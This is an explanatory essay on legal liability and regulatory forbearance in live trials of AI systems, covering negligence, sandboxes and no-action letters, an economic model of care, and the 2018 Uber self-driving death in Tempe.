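# Legal responsibility and regulatory forbearance in live trials of AI systems

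## Who can act when a trial causes harm, and what a regulator's permission changes

A live trial uses an AI system on real people, roads or networks before the system has full approval or a general release. Public authorities often support such trials through forbearance, an official decision not to enforce a rule that still applies. If someone gets hurt, responsibility depends mostly on older law that is not specific to AI, and the authority's promise changes less of that law than a developer might hope. Whether the promise also makes developers less careful is disputed and harder to settle.

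In an invented case, a start-up writes the software that steers a delivery robot, and a grocery chain runs twenty of the robots on the pavements of an American town for six months. State law requires a human attendant within ten metres of each robot. The state transport department has told both companies in writing that it does not intend to enforce this law during the trial, so the chain has one worker in an office watching four robots at a time on screens. On a wet evening, a robot's camera, made by a third company, registers a flooded kerb as flat pavement. The robot tips into the road and hits a cyclist, who breaks her hip.

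The transport department can end the trial and can still penalise the companies if they broke its conditions. Other regulators can open their own cases, perhaps over the office worker's workload or the camera footage. A prosecutor can bring criminal charges if someone's conduct was bad enough. The cyclist can sue for damages. Her health insurer, which paid for the surgery, can usually try to recover the money from whoever was at fault through subrogation, which means it takes over her claim and can generally win only where she could have won.

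They could pursue the start-up as developer, the grocery chain as operator (or "deployer"), the camera's maker as supplier, or the office worker personally. Suing the worker is rarely worthwhile, because employers are generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. The accident may happen even if each company did its own part to the usual standard. Tran (2025), in *Who Foots the Bill?*, calls this the "problem of many hands" and adds that it gets worse when only some of the companies belong to the official trial, since different rules then apply to the same accident. That is the situation here, because the camera maker has no letter from any regulator.

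The transport department is also a possible defendant, though a poor one. Tran compared five regulatory sandboxes, schemes in which a public authority lets selected firms run supervised live trials for a limited time under agreed conditions. Utah's lawmakers had excluded the state's liability, and Tran found no explicit rule either way in the EU, British, Saudi and Brazilian schemes. Tran thinks the state should compensate victims, because an authority that designs and supervises a trial helps to create the risk.

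### The cyclist's routes to damages

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that companies owe this care to everyone they foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. The cyclist is therefore owed it even though she never signed up for the trial. She has to show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her injury. To decide whether it was reasonable to give one person four screens, or to run the robots in heavy rain, courts look at precedent, expert opinion and the industry's usual practice.

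Negligence per se is the American rule that breach of a safety law can itself establish lack of reasonable care. In the standard version, given in the *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), a summary of American injury law that judges often follow, the defendant must have violated, without excuse, a statute designed to prevent the type of accident that occurred, and the victim must belong to the class of people the statute protects. The attendant law presumably exists to stop robots from hitting people in the street, so the cyclist has a good argument.

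The department's letter does not obviously defeat the claim. The *Restatement* excuses a violation in five situations: the violator was a child or incapacitated, took reasonable care in trying to comply, had no reason to know the facts that made the statute apply, faced a confusingly presented requirement, or would have caused more danger by complying. A regulator's promise not to enforce is not among them. The reasonable-care excuse does not fit either, because the companies deliberately ran the robots without attendants. Some courts treat a violation as conclusive proof of negligence, but in those that treat it only as powerful evidence, the companies could still argue to a jury that they were not negligent.

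Under strict liability, defendants are liable for harm they cause even if they were not careless. American courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. They consider how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, whether the activity is common, and how much it benefits society. A grocery robot would almost certainly not qualify. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that frontier AI development conceivably could if, say, systems became able to carry out cyberattacks on their own, but they also note that courts are slow to add new activities.

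*Insuring emerging risks* (2024), from the Institute for Law & AI, describes product liability as strict liability for commercial sellers whose products are defective in design, manufacture or accompanying information. Van der Merwe and colleagues call it a mixture, stricter in some states than in others. Most courts that have faced the question have not treated software alone as a product, but they have been readier to do so when the software is part of a physical object, which helps the cyclist. A trial adds a difficulty because the developer may not have sold anything yet. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts private access and a developer's internal use of its own model among the gaps in product liability.

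Ramakrishnan prefers negligence as the main rule for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind today's leading AI systems, because it is flexible and takes more account of an activity's benefits to outsiders. Most legal scholars of AI have been hostile to negligence. One reason, according to Tran, is that when nobody can explain why a system did what it did, a victim struggles to show that anyone breached a duty or could have foreseen the harm. To address this, Ramakrishnan would borrow a "malfunction" rule from product law. If a model clearly fails legitimate expectations of safe performance, or does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, the victim could go before a jury without further proof of carelessness.

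### Why following the rules is only evidence of care

The companies could still be liable even if they kept every condition that the department set. Van der Merwe and colleagues report that courts typically treat compliance with regulation as necessary for escaping liability but not sufficient. In negligence cases, New Mexico's judges tell juries that compliance with government rules "is evidence of ordinary care, but it is not conclusive" (NMOneSource, *Ordinary care; evidence*). Federal vehicle safety law similarly leaves a company that meets a federal safety standard open to common-law claims (claims under law that judges make case by case). The Arizona Court of Appeals (2005) relied on that provision when it refused to treat federal law as a bar to an injury suit.

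Following a regulator's rules does not rule out negligence, because officials write those rules in advance for the ordinary case and usually know less about the technology than the firm does. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, a jury can still find negligence where reasonable conduct called for additional precautions. If the start-up's own logs recorded cameras failing in the rain, it would have a weak defence in arguing that the trial conditions never mentioned rain.

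In late 2023 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court went further against defendants by broadly barring evidence of compliance from product liability cases. Wittlin's *Evidence of Compliance* calls this a decidedly minority position.

In a live trial, the firm has complied with a relaxed version of the rules. Tran fears that this will still weigh heavily against victims, because a firm that kept to the modified rules does not look at fault and official leniency can look like endorsement. Giving compliance that much weight seems right if officials examined the system closely before relaxing the rules, but if they only agreed not to enforce them, the permission is weak evidence that anyone took care.

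### Five forms of permission, from weakest to strongest

Regulators had relaxed rules for individual firms long before there was a formal scheme for doing so. In 2015 the British Treasury asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, to look into a "safe space" for testing new products on real customers. The FCA published *Regulatory sandbox* (2015) that November. In one of its examples, a firm would offer automated financial advice to a limited number of customers, and human advisers would review the advice before any transaction went through. The scheme opened in 2016. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* confirms that some early participants had to have a qualified adviser check the software's advice, while others had to hold extra capital.

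*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 70 jurisdictions had adopted sandboxes by the early 2020s. Sandboxes for AI came after those for finance. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* cites a 2025 count of 31 national AI-focused sandboxes and names Utah, which legislated in 2024, as the first American state to run one. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox by August 2026.

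Across these schemes, one enforcer's promise does not bind other enforcers or the injured person unless a statute gives it that effect. A regulator can give up only its own power to bring a case, so it cannot waive the cyclist's claim. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that a company with a waiver from Utah has no protection under Californian, federal or foreign law. Legislatures sometimes make a regulator's permission protect against private suits as well, as Congress has in parts of consumer lending.

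| Form of permission | Does the firm still breach the rule? | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Announced enforcement discretion | Yes | Usually nobody |
| No-action letter | Usually yes | At most the regulator that issued it, and sometimes only one office within it |
| Immunity from fines | Yes | The authority that could have fined the firm |
| Waiver | No | The issuing authority, and in effect anyone whose claim depends on that rule |
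| Formal approval | No, within the terms of the approval | The approving authority until it withdraws approval; others only where a statute provides |

Enforcement discretion is a regulator's freedom to choose which breaches to pursue, and officials sometimes announce in advance how they will use it for a whole class of products. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is doing this in a pilot called TEMPO. Makers of certain digital health devices can offer them within a federal programme for chronic illness without first getting the authorisation the law requires. The agency may also agree not to enforce its rules on informed consent and ethics boards, according to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions*. Each maker requests its own statement of what the agency does not intend to enforce, so TEMPO resembles a system of no-action letters.

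In July 2026, Dexcom became the first participant in the FDA's TEMPO pilot, with a glucose-monitoring programme that gives patients "AI insights". The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) warns that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the pilot's devices are effective for these uses, and a patient's lawyer could cite that warning in court.

Officials who announce such a policy can later reverse it, and American courts mostly allow this. Price (2017), in *Reliance on Nonenforcement*, found that courts generally reject the defence that officials promised not to prosecute, even where the result is acutely unfair. They have made a narrow exception for some people whom officials wrongly told that their conduct was lawful. The reason for the distinction is constitutional. The executive may overlook past violations, but if it could also promise to excuse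 future ones, it could cancel laws that only Congress may repeal. Price offers "an uneasy defense" of the doctrine.

A no-action letter is a regulator's written statement that it does not intend to act against a named firm for described conduct. It is more specific than a general policy but, in the United States, often hardly more binding. In 1992 staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, wrote such a letter to the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel. The company wanted to leave a shareholder proposal against anti-gay discrimination out of the papers it sent to shareholders before their annual vote. Investors sued the SEC over the letter and lost, because the letter had not changed anyone's legal rights. In *New York City Employees' Retirement System v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1995), the Second Circuit wrote of such letters,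 "In effect, they bind no one." The SEC and the shareholders could still sue Cracker Barrel, and a court could find a violation despite the letter, as a federal judge had done with another company in 1986.

Other regulators commit themselves somewhat further. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requests for exemptive, no-action and interpretative letters*, a no-action letter from the US commodity futures regulator binds the division that wrote it but not the commissioners, and only the named beneficiary may rely on it. The FCA went further, offering to take no enforcement action over the test from the date of its letter until the trial ended, if the firm kept to the agreed conditions. But it planned to write such letters only where it was reasonably satisfied that the firm was not breaking its rules, and it warned firms that a letter "does not limit businesses' liability towards their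 customers". It conceded that claims for breach of a statutory duty "might be hampered".

Immunity from fines is more secure when a statute grants it, because officials cannot simply change their minds. Under the EU's AI Act, sandbox participants who follow the authority's guidance can avoid administrative fines, but they remain liable for damage to third parties. Utah's AI office can grant weaker protection, with capped fines and time to fix a breach.

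With a waiver, the authority formally suspends a rule for one participant, so the conduct is no longer a breach. If the transport department had been able to suspend the attendant law and had done so, the companies would not have violated it, and the cyclist could not have argued negligence per se. She could still have argued ordinary negligence, on the ground that a careful company would have kept attendants anyway or stopped the robots in heavy rain. In Britain, the FCA likewise expected that where it had waived a rule, the national compensation scheme would cover customers of a failed firm only if the firm had also broken general law, for example through negligence or misrepresentation. Tran's objection to sandboxes is strongest for waivers, because victims lose the benchmark against which a court would have measured the firm's conduct.

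That is one reason waivers are harder to get. The FCA had to be satisfied that the rule was unduly burdensome or would not achieve its purpose, and that a waiver would not harm the FCA's objectives. It could not waive requirements that came from EU law. Staff at the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission can lift a requirement by "exemptive letter" only where the Commission has the power to exempt and has delegated it to them. The exemption then binds the whole Commission.

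Formal approval means that the authority has assessed the firm or product and found that it meets the legal standard. Approval can be limited to a trial. The FCA mainly offered new firms a restricted authorisation, a real licence that covered only the test, and customers could still use the financial ombudsman and the compensation scheme if those bodies covered that kind of activity. Approval is usually good evidence of care, but a victim can still sue unless the law displaces the claim. In the United States, this happens through pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, including state injury claims. According to Chambers, pre-emption applies when Congress has expressly said so, when the state rule conflicts with federal law, or when Congress has closed the whole area to the states. For some medical devices, federal approval defeats many of a patient's claims. Geistfeld (2014),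 in *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*, groups pre-emption with negligence per se and the compliance defence as the doctrines that connect regulation to injury law, and reports that a substantial body of scholarship considers all three a muddle.

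## How fines and lawsuits affect the care a developer takes

A regulator's promise of forbearance usually leaves the injured person free to sue, but it can still make carelessness cheaper for the firm. Economists define the best level of care as the one that gives the lowest total of what the firm spends or gives up on care and the expected harm. Care means anything that makes harm less likely, and expected harm is the size of the harm multiplied by the chance that it happens. Steven Shavell, a professor of law and economics at Harvard, developed much of this theory and surveys it in *Liability for Accidents* (2005).

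In this example, which uses invented figures, a start-up wants to run a six-month live trial of an AI system that sorts patients' messages to their doctors by urgency. A serious fault would leave urgent messages unread for days and cause patients $10 million of harm in total. The start-up can rely on the system alone (low care), pay nurses to recheck a sample of messages (medium care) or pay them to recheck nearly every message (high care).

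| Level of care | Cost of care | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $0 | 3% | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Medium | $100,000 | 1% | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| High | $250,000 | 0.6% | $60,000 | $310,000 |

Medium care is best. High care is safer, but it costs $150,000 more than medium care and removes only $40,000 of expected harm.

If the start-up had to pay for all the harm it caused, as strict liability intends, it would bear these total costs itself and choose medium care without any official telling it to. Negligence law leads to the same choice if courts treat medium care as reasonable, because the firm then pays $100,000 for the nurses and nothing for accidents, whereas low care exposes it to $300,000 in expected damages.

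The two rules can lead the firm to different decisions about whether to run the trial. Under strict liability, a firm that values the trial at $150,000 drops it, because running it would cost $200,000. Under negligence the firm goes ahead, because it pays only for the nurses and the patients bear the remaining risk. Shavell concludes that negligence law can get firms to take enough care but lets them do too much of a risky activity, which in a live trial would mean enrolling too many patients or running for too many months.

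### Victims who do not sue

*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) argues that lawsuits can fail to make firms take enough care because victims may not sue and firms may be unable to pay in full. Regulators, however, know less than each firm does about the risks it creates. A companion paper, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), adds the cost of running each system. Lawsuits cost less to run because courts act only after someone is hurt, while inspectors must be paid every year.

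In the working-paper version of the model, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell explains that some harms rarely reach court because they can be hard to trace, appear only years later, or be spread so thinly across many people that no single victim finds a lawsuit worthwhile. Someone whose garage was crushed by a neighbour's tree knows whom to sue, but a patient whose message waited too long may think the illness progressed quickly. Amir, Chriki and Omer (2024), in *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, describe a version of the problem in AI legal advice, where many customers use the product because they cannot afford a lawyer and therefore cannot easily sue when the advice is wrong.

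Suppose victims recover their losses only 30% of the time. Low care now costs the start-up $90,000 in expected damages, while medium care costs it $130,000, made up of $100,000 for nurses and $30,000 in expected damages. The firm saves $40,000 by dropping the nurses, and the expected harm to patients rises by $200,000. Under strict liability, the firm chooses medium care only if victims recover more than half the time. Under negligence, the threshold is one third, because a careful firm pays no damages. At 30%, the firm therefore chooses low care under both rules.

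A fine can close this gap. For example, a state rule might require nurses to recheck a sample of messages, with a $500,000 fine for firms that skip the checks and a 20% chance that the state finds out. The expected fine of $100,000 raises the expected cost of low care to $190,000, compared with $130,000 for medium care, so the start-up hires the nurses. The fine can have this effect before anyone gets hurt or goes to court, which is also why Tran values administrative fines as preventive signals.

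The fine goes to the state, so it does not compensate patients who never recover their losses. For this reason, Tran distinguishes deterrence from redress and argues that a legal system can achieve one without fully achieving the other.

### What forbearance does to the sum

If the state now promises unconditionally not to enforce its rule during the trial, the expected fine falls to zero. Low care again costs the firm $90,000 and medium care still costs $130,000, so the firm drops the nurses. Patients can still sue as before, but the threat of lawsuits alone was never enough to make the firm careful.

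Forbearance can be conditional. The state could excuse the start-up from other requirements, such as a licence, on condition that the nurses keep checking messages, and could withdraw the protection if they stop. It could also ask for the system's logs every week, raising its chance of noticing a breach to 50%. Low care would then add $250,000 in expected fines, bringing its total cost to $340,000, compared with $130,000 for high care. The firm would have fewer rules to follow than before the trial but a stronger reason to be careful.

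The monitoring does not have to be that good. The start-up saves only $40,000 by cutting corners, so with a fine of $500,000, an 8% chance of losing the protection is enough to cancel the gain. But the firm must believe that the regulator would withdraw the protection. If it privately puts the chance of punishment at 5%, it will drop the nurses. A regulator that has chosen a firm and publicised the trial might not want to admit a mistake. Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University, warns in *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2019) that selecting firms puts a regulator's reputation at stake. In *Regulatory Sandboxes: One Decade On* (2025), she describes sandboxes as highly conducive to regulatory capture, in which officials come to share the interests of the firms they supervise.

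### Why rules cannot do the whole job

Requiring medium care of everyone would set the wrong level for some trials, even if it seems simpler than relying on lawsuits. With the costs and chances in the table, medium care is the right choice only where an accident would do between $5 million and $37.5 million of harm. A trial in one small clinic that could do $2 million of harm should skip the nurses, because they would cost more than the harm they prevent. A national trial that could do $100 million of harm should pay for high care.

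The firm may know which kind of trial it is running when the regulator does not. Shavell assumes that the regulator knows only the spread of risks across firms and so has to set one standard for all of them. In his numerical example, firms could cause from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm. The best single standard requires each firm to spend $86.12 on care, which is too much for firms that could cause less than $55,000 of harm and too little for those that could cause more.

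Shavell proposes using both regulation and lawsuits, with a lower required level of spending on care than under regulation alone. If each firm has $80,000 in assets and faces a 90% chance of a lawsuit after an accident, the best requirement drops to $70, and most firms spend more because they fear being sued. If each has $60,000 and faces a 50% chance, the threat of lawsuits is too weak to help and the best requirement goes back up to $86.12. He notes that combining the two fits the general legal principle that meeting a regulator's requirements does not protect a firm from being sued.

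Shavell was not writing about forbearance, but his result provides a decent theoretical defence of it, within limits. A regulator can reasonably relax a rule where victims are likely to sue successfully and the firm can pay the damages. Where either is doubtful, the rule is the firm's main reason to take care.

Shavell also extends the model to cases where the regulator knows something the firm does not. Suppose the start-up believes that an unchecked system has a 1.5% chance of serious failure when the true figure is 3%. Even if it expected to pay for all the harm, low care would look cheaper, at $150,000 against $200,000. Such misjudgements seem especially likely in a live trial, since one purpose of the trial is to find out how often the system fails. A regulator that has watched several similar trials might have a better estimate.

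### Firms that cannot pay

Now suppose that every victim sues and wins, but the start-up has only $2 million. If a court orders it to pay $10 million, it will pay $2 million and close. Low care therefore costs it $60,000 in expected damages (3% of $2 million), while medium care costs $120,000, including $20,000 of expected damages, so the firm chooses low care. These figures leave out the small effect of care spending on the firm's remaining assets, a simplification Shavell also makes.

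Lawyers call a defendant in this position judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that a firm treats any liability above its assets as equal to its assets, so a start-up with $2 million takes the care that would suit a $2 million accident. In the example, strict liability makes a firm hire the nurses only if it has more than $5 million at stake. Under negligence the threshold is about $3.3 million, in line with Shavell's finding that the problem is milder under negligence because a firm that takes reasonable care escapes liability.

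A low chance of recovery and limited assets can also reduce care together when neither would alone. A firm with unlimited money would choose medium care if victims recovered 60% of the time, and a firm with $6 million would choose it if they always recovered. But a firm with $6 million whose victims recover 60% of the time expects to lose only $3.6 million after an accident. Low care costs it $108,000 and medium care $136,000, so it chooses low care and goes without nurses.

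A moderate fine still deters a poor firm because the firm can pay it. The expected fine of $100,000 would raise the cost of low care for the $2 million start-up to about $160,000, above the $120,000 for medium care. Forbearance is therefore riskier for start-ups than for large companies. Unfortunately, start-ups also have the best claim to it. Allen argues that established banks and technology giants need no special treatment to innovate, and that the case for a sandbox is more persuasive when it helps small newcomers past rules written for bigger firms.

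Insurance can help, but only if the premium depends on the level of care. If an insurer can see whether the nurses are working, it will charge a fair premium of $300,000 for low care, $100,000 for medium care and $60,000 for high care. Adding the cost of care gives the same totals as in the table, so the start-up picks medium care even though it has only $2 million. It would not normally choose to buy this insurance, because going without both insurance and nurses costs it only $60,000. Shavell shows that a firm indifferent to risk never buys insurance against losses it could not pay anyway, which is the main argument for making insurance compulsory, as some trial schemes do.

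If the insurer cannot observe care, it has to charge everyone the same premium. The start-up then pays, say, $300,000 whether or not it hires nurses, and hiring them only adds $100,000 to its costs. Making this kind of cover compulsory can reduce care. An uninsured firm with $8 million would choose medium care, because its expected cost is $180,000 with nurses and $240,000 without them. Once a flat-rate policy covers all its liability, the firm no longer saves anything by hiring nurses, so it drops them.

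Amir and colleagues expect insurers to solve this for AI legal services by monitoring each product's performance and adjusting its premium to match. They think the judgment-proof problem is acute in that market because a small company can serve thousands of people cheaply, and a single systematic error can harm many of them at once. Monitoring a product's error rate is probably easier than monitoring how conscientiously a nurse reads. But an insurer pricing a system's first live trial has no record of past accidents, so its early premiums may be little better than a flat rate.

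The law can also extend liability to parties that have assets of their own and some control over the firm, such as its parent company, as Shavell suggests. A hospital group that hosted the trial might be one such party. The law could also bar firms below a minimum level of assets, but this is crude. A $10 million minimum would exclude a start-up that could easily afford the $200,000 that the trial really costs.

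### Does a waiver weaken the victim's claim?

Allen and Tran argue that a regulator's permission can weaken a victim's lawsuit as well as affect the fine. Allen (2019) observes in *Sandbox Boundaries* that the rules a sandbox lifts typically protect consumers or the stability of the financial system. Tran, citing Allen, adds that a victim bringing an injury claim can no longer prove fault by pointing to a breach of the suspended rule.

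Suppose patients recover damages 60% of the time while the rule on nurse checks is in force, because a firm that skips the checks has plainly broken the law. Medium care then costs the start-up $160,000 and low care $180,000, so the threat of lawsuits is just enough to make it keep the nurses even without a fine. If a waiver makes fault so hard to prove that patients recover damages only 30% of the time, medium care costs $130,000 and low care $90,000, so low care becomes cheaper.

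In this example, the waiver removes both reasons to be careful, while a no-action letter removes only the fine. The firm still breaks the rule, so recovery should stay near 60% and the firm should still choose medium care, unless a court takes the letter as a sign that skipping the checks was acceptable.

Defenders of sandboxes reply that officials rarely lift a rule without replacing it. As Tran acknowledges, firms usually have to build in safeguards before they can join. Those safeguards can become the new standard of care. Allen herself prefers a version of this design, with case-by-case relief and continuing supervision instead of the clean exemption from licensing that Australia offered. One of her models is a 2016 bill in Congress under which each firm would have signed an "enforceable compliance agreement" that replaced the general law in its dealings with the agency.

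If the start-up's agreement requires sample checks and a court treats a breach as strong evidence of fault, patients can again recover 60% of the time from a firm that skips the checks, but perhaps only 30% of the time from a firm that keeps to the agreement. Low care then costs $180,000 and medium care $130,000. This $50,000 gap is larger than under the original rule because complying now also helps the firm in court. Conditions written for one trial can also fit its risks better than a general rule, which makes it less of a problem that the regulator cannot tell firms apart.

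This seems right, but it depends on details that sandbox schemes may leave open. A trial agreement is not a statute, so breaking it would probably be only evidence of negligence, not negligence per se. The patient also has to be able to see the agreement. And if the conditions ask for less than medium care, the firm can cite its compliance as a defence. Tran thinks competition will weaken the conditions, as firms shop for the most lenient sandbox and governments try to attract them. Allen feared the same under the 2016 bill, because a firm could have applied to the most lenient agency and the other agencies would have been largely bound by the result.

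Allen has since become more sceptical, calling it "foolhardy" to rush into sandboxes that roll back legal protections for generative AI. She also notes that the few independent studies of financial sandboxes measured the money firms raised and the patents they obtained, so they do not show whether firms became less careful.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that liability can also discourage useful activity, because courts make errors and this creates uncertainty. They conclude that complying with safety standards should sometimes reduce or remove a firm's liability. Their case is strongest where an activity benefits the public more than the firm. Suppose the message-sorting trial has a total cost of $200,000, earns the start-up $190,000 and brings patients another $100,000 of benefits. The trial is worth running, but a firm facing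 full liability would cancel it, while one that owed nothing after taking medium care would go ahead. However, the proposal assumes that officials find out how risky firms are before setting the standards, so it offers little support to a regulator that suspends a rule without looking closely at the system.

The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, takes a position between these. Its *Response to Bureau of Consumer Financial Protection Request for Information* recommends that sandbox firms compensate customers whom they harm by violating consumer protection law, but that regulators not impose fines meant to punish or deter. In the example, a firm that keeps the nurses breaks no law and owes nothing, so compensation alone gives it enough reason to keep them if harmed patients obtain compensation more than a third of the time. The effect also depends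 on which rules the sandbox has waived, because a firm cannot violate a law that no longer applies to it.

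## Road testing: the 2018 Uber death in Tempe and the 2023 Cruise crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. Uber had stopped giving free rides in its test cars four months earlier to concentrate on development, so the car was on the road only for testing.

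*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), is the fullest account of the Tempe crash. The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates transport accidents to find their causes. The report does not determine legal fault, and a federal statute bars the use of any part of such a report in a lawsuit for damages.

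### What went wrong in the car

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. Full braking at any point in the next 3.5 seconds would have stopped the car in time.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What happened in the car |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | The car continued at about 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, not moving | No change |
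| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | No change |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle, first as stationary and then as travelling along the next lane | No change |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The software planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Steering around her was no longer possible, and the software held back from braking for one second |
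| 0.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | An alarm sounded and the software began a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Vasquez took the wheel |

Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. The risk was easy to foresee. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing in the middle of the block, and its training course used motorised dummies to prepare them for such crossings.

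Uber built in the one-second delay deliberately because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. In an emergency, the software held off braking while it checked the hazard or the safety driver took over. It gave the driver no warning when the delay began. If the limited braking that Uber allowed could not prevent a crash after the delay, the car would not brake hard to make the crash less severe.

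The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. Uber and Volvo said the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere, and that the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should have priority, and the two then ran together. A lawyer for the family could have used this to argue that a precaution had been available before the crash, though American courts restrict the use of later repairs as proof of negligence.

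Without these layers, safety depended heavily on Vasquez. Phone records showed that her account had streamed a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards the centre console for about a third of the time the car was moving, including a five-second stretch that ended one second before the impact. NTSB investigators concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and Tempe's police called the crash "entirely avoidable". At her sentencing, her lawyers said that the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat and that she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone, on her knee. She had told investigators that she was using the car's tablet, but its data showed that she had not touched it in the 19 minutes before the crash.

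### How Uber supervised its drivers

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and a lack of safeguards against their inattention, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department. Its head of operations also served as safety manager and had no experience in safety management.

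Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to take notes on the software. It then gave both jobs to one person, explaining that a new tablet had made note-taking simpler and that the change allowed it to run more cars. In the economic model of care, Uber cut its spending on care while increasing its activity. The second person would also have witnessed any phone use.

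Uber filmed its drivers, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones, fired nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked a recording of Vasquez, who had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode and earned a performance award a few months before the crash.

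Research on automation made this kind of lapse predictable. People pay less attention to an automated system the less often it fails, so a safety driver's job gets harder to do well as the software improves. The NTSB wrote that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. A company that relies on one unsupervised person as its final safeguard should therefore expect some of its drivers to stop paying attention, though this does not excuse a driver for watching television.

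### Arizona had few rules to relax

Uber had no waiver or no-action letter for its Arizona tests because the state did not require developers to apply for permission. Governor Doug Ducey's 2015 executive order required only that someone, inside the car or elsewhere, be able to direct the car if necessary. A second order, issued 17 days before the crash, asked companies testing cars with nobody inside to declare that they met a few basic conditions, but the state's transport department had no process for checking the declarations. Companies with a person in the car only had to follow the law that applied to everyone, so Uber never filed anything.

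Federal oversight was also limited. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety standards for vehicles, had no standard for automated driving. It invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but did not require or evaluate them. By late 2019, 16 companies had submitted assessments, while 62 held permits to test in California. Uber submitted its first in November 2018, after the crash. Uber broke no federal standard by switching off Volvo's emergency braking, because no standard required emergency braking.

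The NTSB found that Arizona's insufficient oversight contributed to the Tempe crash and recommended that the state review each developer's safety plan before allowing tests. The comparison with forbearance is imperfect. A regulator that agrees not to enforce a rule usually knows which firm it is dealing with and can attach conditions, but Arizona had not collected the information it would have needed to set any.

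### The family's claims

Herzberg's husband and daughter settled with Uber within 11 days. Vanian (2018), in *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*, reported that their lawyer did not reveal the terms, and an Associated Press report carried by Courthouse News found no indication that they had filed a lawsuit. The settlement spared the family years of litigation, in which Uber's lawyers would probably have pointed out that Herzberg crossed illegally and had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood. Arizona reduces damages by the victim's share of the fault.

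Because the family settled with Uber, no court decided whether it was negligent to run the car with one driver, no supervision and no emergency braking. They settled more than a year before the NTSB finished its investigation. Other developers learned that Uber had paid something, but not how much, so a settlement like this is a weak signal of how much care is worth taking.

The family also demanded $10 million from Arizona, arguing that the governor had invited Uber in without properly investigating whether its cars were safe, according to the Phoenix New Times' *$10M Claim Blames Ducey, State for Uber Self-Driving Crash That Killed Woman*. They filed a separate $10 million claim against the city of Tempe over a brick path on the central reservation that seemed to lead pedestrians into the road. The city replaced the path with rocks and plants. The governor's office would not comment on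 the claim against the state and did not know whether a lawsuit had followed. Neither claim appears to have produced a payment.

Government immunity was a serious obstacle to the claim against Arizona. Before the crash, the governor's chief of staff had told the Phoenix New Times that the state would probably not be liable if a self-driving car killed someone. The law gave this view some support. The Associated Press (2019) reported an Arizona appeal ruling that Phoenix was immune from a lawsuit by a girl hit by a car at an outdated bus stop, because the city had made a policy decision not to modernise the stop. Inviting an industry to test on the roads looks even more like a policy decision, so Tran's proposal that the state should compensate victims of trials it encourages would probably need legislation in Arizona.

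### The governor's suspension

Ducey suspended Uber's testing on 26 March, eight days after the crash. Korosec (2018), in *Uber's Self-Driving Vehicle Tests Have Been Suspended by Arizona's Governor*, called this notable because Ducey had promoted light regulation to attract technology companies. Uber had already stopped its road tests everywhere by then, and it closed its Tempe operation in May. The suspension applied only to Uber, and as late as November 2019 any other company could still test in Arizona exactly as Uber had.

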